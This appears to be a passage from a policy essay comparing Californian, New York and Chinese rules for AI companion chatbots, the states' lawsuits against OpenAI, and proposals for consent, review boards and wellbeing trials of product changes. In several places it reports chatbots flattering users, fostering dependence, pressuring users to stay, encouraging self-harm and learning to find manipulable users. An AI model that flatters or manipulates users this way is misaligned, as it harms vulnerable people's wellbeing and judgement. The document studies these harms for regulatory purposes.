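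Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, argue that people are much less likely to become emotionally dependent when they clearly know they are talking to a machine. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because its participants had signed up to use an AI chatbot and still grew attached to it. Their sessions lasted five to ten minutes, too short for a two-hour or three-hour reminder to appear. Reminders may do more for people who talk to a chatbot for hours, but the trials barely studied such people.

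China also requires a service to stop promptly when a user asks to exit, whether by button, voice or keyword, and forbids it from prolonging the conversation to keep them there. This would prohibit the emotional pressure that De Freitas described in companion apps. The rule is one of the more enforceable in the three laws because an inspector can test it by asking to exit.

### Dependence and flattery

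*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares China's draft with the two American laws. In Xin's account, the American approach lets people decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their social relationships.

The final Chinese rules prohibit catering excessively to users in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. They also prohibit making dependence, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. California and New York have no equivalent. The Chinese rules come closer to covering sycophancy than the EU's ban on manipulation, because a regulator would not have to show that flattery led someone into a harmful decision.

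Proving a breach could still be difficult. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth increased attachment, but saw no sign that it made people lonelier, so evidence of attachment alone would not show damage to relationships. The rule about goals has a different weakness, because a company can train a chatbot on user ratings, as OpenAI did, and end up with a flattering one without making dependence a goal.

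### Users in crisis

New York prohibits anyone from offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, the company must make "reasonable efforts" to do both and must refer users to services such as the 988 crisis line. California requires similar referrals, but its protocol must also prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. This matters because some families allege that a chatbot encouraged their relatives to harm themselves. California also requires companies to publish details of their protocols.

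China's draft went much further, requiring companies to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the product, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. If a user explicitly talked about suicide or self-harm, a staff member had to take over the conversation. Singer and Sheehan report the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

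The final rules drop the requirement for a human takeover and the explicit duty to assess every user's emotions. Companies must still identify risks to users promptly. If they find a user having extreme mood swings, the chatbot must offer calming words and encourage the user to seek help. When a user is clearly in danger of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the company must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

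Much of this wording applies only when a company "discovers" a problem. But a company mostly can't avoid these duties by not looking, because it must also identify risks and be able to warn about excessive dependence. In practice, it will need software that checks its users' conversations for signs of distress and dependence.

### Children and other vulnerable users

California's extra protections for minors apply only when the company "knows" that a user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages may have to apply them to few users. For known minors, the company must give the notices in the table and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. It must also warn every user that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

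China requires companies to identify minors and switch them to a special mode. It bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other companion service. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. An earlier draft would have banned chatbots from imitating an elderly user's relatives, but the final text only calls for companies to guide elderly users and warn them of risks.

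Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final rules for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and want mental condition to count as well. An adult with severe depression may need more protection than a cheerful 17-year-old, but a company would have to know who is depressed to provide it.

### What companies must report

None of the three laws requires a company to measure how its chatbot changes the average user's mood or wellbeing. New York requires no regular reports. Starting in July 2027, California requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Each report must include how many times the company referred users to crisis services and describe its protocols for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

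The count of referrals will be hard to interpret. If it doubles, the service may have twice as many users, its software may have become better at spotting distress, or the chatbot may be making people more desperate. SB 243 limits the report to listed items, which do not include the number of users, so readers will not be able to calculate a rate from it. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it does not require a comparison between users of different versions or between users and non-users.

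According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts arose, whether the user expressed them or the chatbot prompted them. Companies would also have needed regular outside audits with published summaries, and would have had to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users unpredictably, a technique that can encourage compulsive use. The enacted law contains none of these requirements. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill at that earlier stage.

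China requires a security assessment when a company launches a companion service, adds related features, or makes a major change through new technology. It also requires one when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The monthly-user threshold is 1/450 of the EU's threshold for a "very large" platform, so the rule covers many smaller companion apps.

The company carries out the assessment itself and sends it to the provincial internet regulator, which reviews such reports every year and can order a new assessment or inspect the company. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment, and must refuse or remove apps that break the rules. The assessment covers the number and ages of users, how long they use the service, complaints, and how the company identifies and handles users in extreme states. It does not have to cover average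 mood, loneliness or life satisfaction, although a clause on "other" important matters may let regulators ask for them. The rules do not require the company to publish the assessment.

A Chinese company might therefore need a new assessment if it released an update like OpenAI's of April 2025 and the update counted as a major change. Its report could describe an excellent system for handling suicidal users without identifying that the chatbot had begun flattering other users. Dong and Wang propose adding a mechanism for testing risks beforehand.

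### Ethics review and consent in China

China has also introduced something closer to an institutional review board. Separate AI ethics rules, issued in spring 2026, require an ethics review of certain AI research and development. Projects on a high-risk list then need a second review by outside experts. The list includes systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. Duan and colleagues think the list is likely to cover human-like companion AI.

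Unlike an audit, this review would take place during development, when a company can still change the design. But the company may skip the second review if it has already gone through another official process that made ethics a condition of approval. Duan and colleagues suggest that the security assessment and algorithm filing for companion services might qualify, in which case the outside experts might never see the product.

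Neither kind of review involves asking users whether they agree to a new version of a chatbot. The final Chinese rules require a user's separate consent before a company trains its models on sensitive personal information from conversations, which would probably include talk of depression. The draft had required consent for all conversation data, but Singer and Sheehan had expected the government to soften that requirement because Chinese companies rely heavily on such data. The consent covers only the use of conversation data, so a company could still make its chatbot warmer or colder without asking users.

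### The privacy cost of looking for distress

All three laws in practice require companies to scan conversations with software, because a company can't refer suicidal users to a crisis line without first identifying them. China's version is the most intrusive, because companies must also look for dependence and extreme emotion, and must ask users to register with details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. The draft had required those contacts only for minors and elderly people.

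In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an interview published by the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Xin warns that people tell companion chatbots their innermost thoughts, which companies may exploit commercially. A chatbot can also use these thoughts to find users' emotional weak points. This concern is serious because, in an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to identify the users it could manipulate. Software that finds vulnerable people to protect them could also help a company target them.

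China's rules partly protect against this by requiring companies to secure conversation data, let users delete it, and get explicit consent before sharing it with third parties, unless another law allows the sharing. These requirements do less to limit how a company itself uses what it learns.

False alarms are another problem. If 1,000 of a service's million users are in serious danger, and its software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, or about eleven false alarms for every real case it catches. Showing a helpline number to people who don't need it does little harm, but contacting their relatives would seriously invade their privacy and could be dangerous for someone whose distress comes from a violent parent or partner. China's rules reasonably reserve that step for users who are clearly in danger, but software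 will still make mistakes about who those users are.

A user may also hide their feelings if they expect the company to act on them, for example by calling the user's mother.

Measuring a chatbot's average effect would be much less intrusive. A company could ask volunteers to use one of two versions and answer a short questionnaire about their mood and loneliness. Nobody would have to read their conversations. With about 6,300 people per version, the company would have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. This could not replace crisis detection, because it would not help someone who is suicidal now. But the three laws require only the kind of measurement that intrudes most on individuals, which would not show whether an update had made users feel worse on average.

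### Penalties

The New York State Senate's *Section 1703* lets the state's attorney general ask a court to stop a violation and seek up to $15,000 a day. In California, anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher, plus legal fees. The right to sue may work for a family whose child was in crisis, but it is little use against a small shift in population mood, because no individual could prove that the chatbot, rather than a bad week at work, had made them feel slightly worse.

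China's final rules include fines, which the draft did not. Regulators can fine a company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct a breach or commits a serious one, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if the breach harms people's life or health. The maximum fine equals two days of New York's penalty. Regulators can also suspend new registrations or order a company to stop providing the service, which is a greater threat than the fines.

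### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

The most prominent state cases against a chatbot company rest on older consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their central claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. The states allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about the risks.

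The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, impose penalties and award damages. Some also ask for limits on developing self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, a demand that has little to do with users' moods.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). These measures address the claims about children better than the claim that the product was too agreeable. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update could help either side, since it shows that the company released an overly agreeable model but withdrew it within days.

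Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, writes that the suits follow Meta's settlement over children's safety, as states extend their scrutiny from social media to AI. The coalition is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta, and all its attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and British Columbia followed in September. These cases could force OpenAI to disclose internal research, as Meta had to in its litigation. The allegations remain unproven.

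### Federal inquiries and newer proposals

In September 2025, the FTC opened an inquiry into how several leading chatbots affect children. It ordered companies to explain, among other things, how they measure and monitor negative effects on young users. This is closer to asking about average effects than anything in the three companion laws. However, the order did not require companies to run new tests, and the inquiry did not cover adults.

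The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes how scrutiny from the FTC and Congress shaped the 2025 chatbot proposals, most of which focused on transparency, safety protocols and young people. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bipartisan federal bill to protect children from "predatory AI chatbots". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* would prohibit companion features considered unsafe for minors. The bill passed committee and reached its third reading, the stage before a full Senate vote.

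State laws also face a challenge from the federal government. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that the order does not override state laws as an act of Congress could. The task force can argue that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. A required notice that a chatbot is not human may be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a rule about how warmly the chatbot can talk.

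## Proposals for consent and review compared

Under the AI companion laws of California, New York and China, a company can make its chatbot warmer or colder without asking users or finding out how they feel afterwards. Lawyers, ethicists and researchers have proposed ways to close such gaps since at least 2013. Some want companies to ask users for permission, while others would let a committee or regulator decide on users' behalf. They disagree most about testing. If a company needs consent to test a change but not to release it untested, it may skip the test.

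### Asking before every experiment

*The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (Grimmelmann, 2015) makes the best-known case for asking people first. Academics who manipulate people's surroundings to test their reactions typically need informed consent and IRB approval. Facebook had neither for its 2012 experiment. The dating site OkCupid also had neither when it deliberately described some couples as compatible although its software had rated them a poor match.

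Grimmelmann is most worried about "IRB laundering", in which a university escapes review and consent requirements by leaving enough of a study to an unregulated company. Cornell's part in the Facebook experiment shows how this can happen, even unintentionally. Universities could fix much of the problem themselves by reviewing any study their staff help design, whoever collects the data.

Other writers want consent rules that apply directly to companies. Gleibs (2015), in *The importance of informed consent in social media research*, argues that consent is still vital in large experiments because it protects people's privacy, autonomy and control. A law review note, *Informed Consent for Human Testing* (2016), calls for structured consent standards because, without them, regulators can deal with abuses only case by case. The bioethicist Craig Klugman, in *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed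 Consent*, wants state or federal oversight because companies could have followed research ethics voluntarily and chose not to. The DETOUR Act would have made some of these proposals law for the largest platforms.

Asking for consent is easy, since websites already get people to accept cookies with one click. But a click on an unread notice is hardly better evidence of agreement than a click on the terms of service. A useful request would have to tell people what might change, how long it might last and how to withdraw.

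Defining an experiment is harder. Grimmelmann told the journalist Katy Waldman that exposing people to something that causes "changes in psychological status" is experimentation and would require informed consent. A new ranking formula or chatbot model released to everyone can also cause such changes, so the definition, taken literally, would require a company to get every user's consent before any release that might affect mood. If the rule covered only research, a company that made the same change on a hunch would not need anyone's consent.

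### Meyer's defence of testing

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, thinks it is a moral mistake to treat testing a policy more strictly than imposing it untested on everyone. In her example, a chief executive wonders whether employees would save more for retirement if a letter told them what colleagues of their age were saving. Few people would object if the executive sent the letter to everyone on a hunch. Sending it to a random half of the staff would show whether it worked, but might cause outrage. Meyer calls this reaction the "A/B illusion". She argues that if giving everyone A and giving everyone B are both acceptable, it should also be acceptable to assign people to A or B at random to find out which is better. Sending the untested letter to everyone also lacks informed consent, because employees cannot give informed consent to unknown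 effects.

Meyer defends experiments without consent only when the risk is low, the purpose is to learn how a practice affects the people subject to it, and asking for consent is likely to spoil the result. Meyer also supports review beforehand by people with less at stake than the researchers, and debriefing afterwards. The law professor Ryan Calo had objected that companies sometimes experiment to extract more money from customers, and Meyer's conditions exclude such tests. They also exclude tests of practices that are wrong in themselves and should be stopped, as would be the case if Facebook wanted to skew an election.

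Meyer's argument fits OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025 well. OpenAI was considering releasing the new model to everyone, so an initial test on a small group exposed fewer people to the risk. The test's flaw was that it did not measure users' wellbeing.

The argument fits Facebook's 2012 experiment less well. Meyer points out that earlier studies had not settled which theory about friends' posts was right, and that ignoring the question would also have been irresponsible. But Facebook was not considering a feed that hid 90% of everyone's positive posts, and few users would have accepted one. People assigned to the highest omission rates therefore got a worse feed than any Facebook was likely to release. Meyer's defence would apply much better to a trial of two rankings that Facebook might have adopted.

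Secrecy is another difference between a test and a release. When a company changes everyone's chatbot, users can compare experiences and complain, as they did about GPT-4o. In a hidden experiment, only the company can compare the groups, so people have a reason to distrust secret tests even when the risk is small. But this is a weak reason to prefer untested releases, because users won't notice a shift of 0.05 standard deviations by comparing experiences.

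### Why people object to experiments

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies, with 5,873 participants, on whether people object to experiments comparing policies they would accept individually. In the first study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. In one version he printed the precautions on doctors' badges, in another he put them on posters, and in a third he ran an experiment comparing the two. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the appropriateness of the badges at 3.93, the posters at 4.35 and the experiment at 2.74.

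The same pattern appeared in six of seven scenarios outside hospitals, including genetic testing and self-driving cars, but not in the one about basic income. Healthcare workers objected about as strongly as the public did. In another scenario, patients at a walk-in clinic saw whichever doctor was free. Some doctors always prescribed one approved drug, and the others always prescribed another. Chance already decided which drug a patient got, yet people rated a formal experiment lower, by 0.64 SD in one sample and 0.15 SD in another. The smaller difference just missed statistical significance.

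Participants' comments suggest that some people care about consent, but inconsistently. In the four experiments where the researchers classified the comments, 18% of people who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% raised this objection to a policy imposed on everyone, although neither scenario mentioned consent. Another 24% complained about "guinea pigs" or experimentation itself. Some participants assumed that experts already knew, or should know, which option was better.

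Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that people might dislike one of the options rather than the experiment itself. Suppose that 30% of diners cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts. A dairy dessert or a peanut dessert would each be unacceptable to 30%, but assigning one of the two at random would be unacceptable to 60%. A fair test therefore compares the experiment with each person's least favourite option. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this comparison for seven of the scenarios by pairing ratings from different people, because each participant had rated only one decision. The experiments scored 3.48 and the least favourite options 3.44.

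Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate all three decisions. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than people's own less favoured policy. Across the five, 24% of participants objected to the experiment without objecting to either policy, while 44% ranked the experiment worst and 37% ranked it best. The lower average scores answer the dessert objection for those four scenarios, but not the separate complaint by Dietvorst and colleagues that the hospital and drug stories make the experimenter look negligent or unsure how to treat patients.

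Later work has not settled how general experiment aversion is. Nina Mazar and two colleagues reproduced the original finding in 2023 but did not find it consistently in six modified versions, and concluded that it did not generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli objected in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the modified versions changed too many things at once to show why the results differed. Vogt, Heck and colleagues reported surveys from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% of participants rated the experiment below their least favourite option, and 6% to 35% rated it above their favourite. The paper also cites other work in which many people objected even when the researchers specified that participants would give consent.

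The surveys are best read as evidence that a sizeable minority dislikes experiments themselves, at least in medicine. None of them covered a feed or chatbot that might alter users' mood, so the result may not apply there. It also doesn't show that companies should stop asking for consent. Someone who objects to the test but not the release can resolve the inconsistency by accepting both or by demanding a say in both. Meyer and colleagues accept that insisting on consent to untested policies is often reasonable.

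The surveys show why companies might prefer not to disclose their tests. Meyer and colleagues warn that decision-makers who expect complaints may release changes untested or run their tests in secret.

### How many volunteers a test needs

A test limited to volunteers needs enough of them to detect an effect. With two equal groups, each needs roughly 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² people, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

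The table also includes recruitment estimates based on the response rate from Meta's Facebook deactivation trial, about one participant for every 530 invitations, and the recruitment cost from the study by Stray and colleagues, about $43 per participant.

| Effect to detect | People per group | Invitations for two groups | Recruitment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 1.7 million | $135,000 |
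| 0.05 SD | 6,300 | 6.7 million | $540,000 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,000 | 42 million | $3.4 million |

A company with hundreds of millions of users could manage these numbers. Even the largest test in the table would need fewer than one in 6,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. OpenAI could also send the invitations through its own product, which should cost less than outside advertising. Recruitment would be much harder for a companion app with 100,000 users, because one in eight would have to volunteer for a test that could detect an effect of 0.05 SD. University teams face the same difficulty. The trial of warm and distant chatbots by Kirk and colleagues, with about 2,000 people, could not reliably detect an effect that small.

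Researchers need fewer participants if they measure mood before the change as well as after it. If the two scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one roughly halves the required sample, to about 3,200 per group to detect an effect of 0.05 SD. A company can also give the new version to fewer people by comparing them with a larger group on the old one. If the comparison group is ten times as large, only about 3,500 people would need to try the new version.

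Partial exposure, as in the study by Stray and colleagues, further increases the number of participants needed. If an altered feed accounts for half of what people see, an effect of 0.05 SD may appear as 0.025 SD, and the test then needs about 25,000 people per group.

An average effect is also a poor guide to the effect on people at greatest risk. If about 3.6% of people have severe distress, as in the data that Tomitaka and colleagues analysed, an ordinary sample would need around 350,000 volunteers to detect an effect of 0.05 SD within that group. Recruiting distressed people specifically would take far fewer volunteers but would require much more careful screening and support.

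Volunteers may also react differently from everyone else. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people who dislike experiments are less likely to join them and more likely to drop out. Someone who distrusts the company may respond differently to a warmer chatbot than an enthusiast would. Recruiting more volunteers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

Dropping the consent requirement would only partly solve the problem. A company can record clicks without asking anyone, but to learn how people feel it normally has to ask them, and they can ignore the question. If 5% of users answered a mood survey, the company would have to send it to about 1.6 million people to detect a difference in mood of 0.02 SD. Those who answered would also be self-selected, though the company could at least compare their age and past use with those of nonrespondents.

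### A standing panel of volunteers

A company could keep a panel of users who have agreed to try changes, instead of recruiting from scratch each time. A sociologist writing in Time after the Facebook controversy pointed to the genetic testing company 23andMe, many of whose customers volunteered their data for research when asked. An article in Communications of the ACM suggests user profiles where people choose which kinds of study to join. Its writer worries that a review board could become a bottleneck if a company ran hundreds of A/B tests at a time. In 2025, OpenAI promised an opt-in "alpha" test for some releases of its AI models.

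A panel of 100,000 people could support seven separate tests at once, each able to detect an effect of 0.05 SD, or a single test able to detect 0.02 SD. Members would know that their feed or chatbot might change but not when or how, much as participants did in the study by Stray and colleagues. Withholding these details protects the results better than announcing each change, but it gives people less information, so the company would need to set limits in advance, such as a maximum share of posts it could hide, and explain each test afterwards.

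Panels work better for chatbots than for feeds. Chatbot conversations are mostly private, whereas a feed's effects partly depend on what a user's friends see and post. If 100,000 members are scattered among hundreds of millions of users, almost all their friends still have the old feed. The test could then miss effects like those that Facebook's arrival may have had on whole colleges. Members' consent also doesn't protect bystanders.

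Outside researchers can run panels too, but only on systems they can change. Condom-Tibau and colleagues write that researchers on closed platforms cannot change the system, observe what users saw, or learn how it works. Open platforms such as Bluesky reduce these obstacles. To study ways of limiting emotional manipulation, researchers there have already altered the software people use to read posts. Such studies are a good way to learn about ranking in general, but they can't show whether next month's update to Instagram will make people sadder, because only Meta has that update.

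### Review boards inside companies

A review board can protect people who have no chance to refuse. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, Calo (2013) proposed such boards for companies a year before Facebook's experiment became public. A government agency or the industry would first commission a set of ethical principles modelled on the Belmont Report, the founding American statement on research ethics. Each company that studied its customers at scale would then form a small committee of employees with varied training, such as law and engineering. The committee would fast-track projects clearly intended to benefit customers and examine others more closely, such as a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through adverts before demanding a refund.

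Calo did not want to impose university rules on companies, which have to move quickly and protect trade secrets. He suggested instead that a company whose review board was robust and open enough might get some protection from action by the Federal Trade Commission. He called the idea a thought experiment and expected some companies to game it.

The fast track is the weak point for projects that affect mood, because good intentions could qualify a project for lighter review. Facebook presented its 2018 ranking change as good for users' wellbeing, and OpenAI meant its April 2025 update to make ChatGPT more helpful, so both could have qualified. A board would do better to sort projects by how many people they might affect and how strongly.

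In October 2014, Facebook announced a process that required an internal panel of senior researchers and staff from engineering, law, privacy and policy to give extra review to research on deeply personal subjects, including emotions. In *Evolving the IRB* (2016), Facebook employees Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva describe the company's process and argue that existing ethical guidelines do not always address the decisions industry researchers face, so companies should develop principles suited to their own circumstances.

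Under these rules, the 2012 experiment would have gone to the panel, which might have reduced the share of posts hidden. But a panel of employees has a conflict of interest. University boards in the United States must include at least one person from outside the institution and one who is not a scientist. Meyer considers this a significant advantage over a board of only company insiders, although one person often fills both roles and may have little influence. Trade secrets are not a good reason to exclude outsiders, because companies could have them sign confidentiality agreements.

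Even a good board mostly reviews plans, and Meyer notes that university boards almost never check whether researchers follow the plans they approved. She adds that boards can block valuable studies as well as let bad ones through. She would like companies to try several kinds of board and compare the results, but doubts they will. A board could still have helped OpenAI in April 2025, because an outside member with the power to delay the release could have responded to the testers' unease by asking for a sycophancy test.

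### Treating a release as an experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing a technology whose effects are still uncertain is an experiment on society. It should therefore meet ethical conditions, he says, whether it is a test that divides people into groups or a general release.

He lists 16 conditions, derived from the principles of medical ethics. Several are about limiting harm. Developers should contain the risks, expand gradually, monitor the effects and be able and willing to stop. Others concern the people affected, who should know about the experiment and be able to influence it or withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve it. Vulnerable people should be left out or get extra protection, and harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

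OpenAI's April 2025 update would have done fairly well on stopping, since the company restored an older model within days, but badly on informing users and monitoring their wellbeing. To allow withdrawal, OpenAI would have had to keep the old version available to anyone who wanted it, which is feasible for a few weeks but expensive if a company has to run every past model. The conditions are demanding, but someone still has to decide how much monitoring is enough and which body should give approval.

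A regulator could make those decisions. Meyer defends A/B tests but thinks some categories of innovation should go through trials in small groups before general release, as new drugs do. She does not say that feeds or chatbots are among them. She also argues in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015) that requiring evidence of safety beforehand would not be feasible for most innovations. Clearance would therefore need a threshold, such as a new default model or a ranking change that affects more than a tenth of what users see. A company might divide a large change into small ones to stay below it.

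Most proposals to test AI models before release concern dangers other than shifts in mood. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from deploying the most advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The bill is mainly about risks such as loss of control and use by hostile powers, so a model could pass while flattering its users. The bill does not require a wellbeing trial, though the programme could include one.

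A regulator could instead let releases go ahead and require companies to measure the results. The company would keep a random group of users on the old version for a month or two and survey both groups. Unlike the risk assessments that EU law requires, this would produce an estimate of the effect in standard deviations (SD). It would also be better at detecting gradual change. If five updates each lower mood by 0.01 SD, detecting one of them alone would take about 157,000 people per group, but detecting their combined effect of 0.05 SD would take 6,300 if one group stayed on the old version throughout. The regulator would need a rule for ending the comparison early, because TikTok's withheld protections show that the old version may be the dangerous one.

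### Three situations

The table shows how the proposals would apply to a hidden feed experiment like Facebook's in 2012, a chatbot update like OpenAI's in 2025, and a ranking change like Facebook's in 2018. Facebook released the 2018 change without any published test of its effect on mood.

| Proposal | Hidden feed experiment | Chatbot update for everyone | Ranking change never tested for mood | Main cost |
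|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for each study | Prevents it | Covers only the A/B test | Misses it | Recruitment and fewer tests |
| Standing panel | Replaces it with volunteers | Could find common effects | Helps only if the company uses the panel | Delay and unusual participants |
| Facebook's review process | Reviews it in private | Covers it only if it counts as research | Covers it only if it counts as research | Staff time |
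| Calo's boards | Review it in private | May fast-track it | May fast-track it | Staff time |
| Van de Poel's conditions | Require information and a way out | Require gradual release and monitoring | Require gradual release and monitoring | Keeping old versions available |
| Clearance by a regulator | May be too small to qualify | Delays it until a trial ends | Delays it until a trial ends | Slower improvements |
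| Monitoring by a regulator | Finds it only if records are available | Finds common effects after release | Finds common effects after release | Surveys, and harm in the meantime |

Consent is the best protection against the hidden experiment because it lets participants refuse. A review board might have approved the experiment with lower omission rates, and users would still not have known about it. Requiring clearance from a regulator would add little if a test this small and brief were exempt.

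The outcome of testing the chatbot update would have depended largely on what the test measured. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth improved mood after each chat but not longer-term health. A panel that rated its mood only after each chat might therefore have approved the flattering GPT-4o. A month-long trial with questions about attachment and judgement would have been more likely to find a problem, but it would have delayed good updates as well as bad ones by a month.

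A test of a few thousand people is unlikely to find rare crises. Suppose an update triggered a psychiatric emergency in one user out of 100,000. A test group of 6,300 would have about a 6% chance of including even one case, but a release to 500 million people would cause 5,000. Under any consent rule, finding such harm requires incident reports and checks on what the chatbot writes to people in distress.

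Proposals triggered by research have the most trouble with untested ranking changes, because a company can make one without running a study. Only a duty triggered by the release itself would have forced Facebook to check for an effect on mood in 2018. Even then, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05 SD fall in mood would miss one such fall in five, and about one in 40 harmless changes would look harmful by chance. A regulator would therefore need to follow up the first result before reaching a conclusion.
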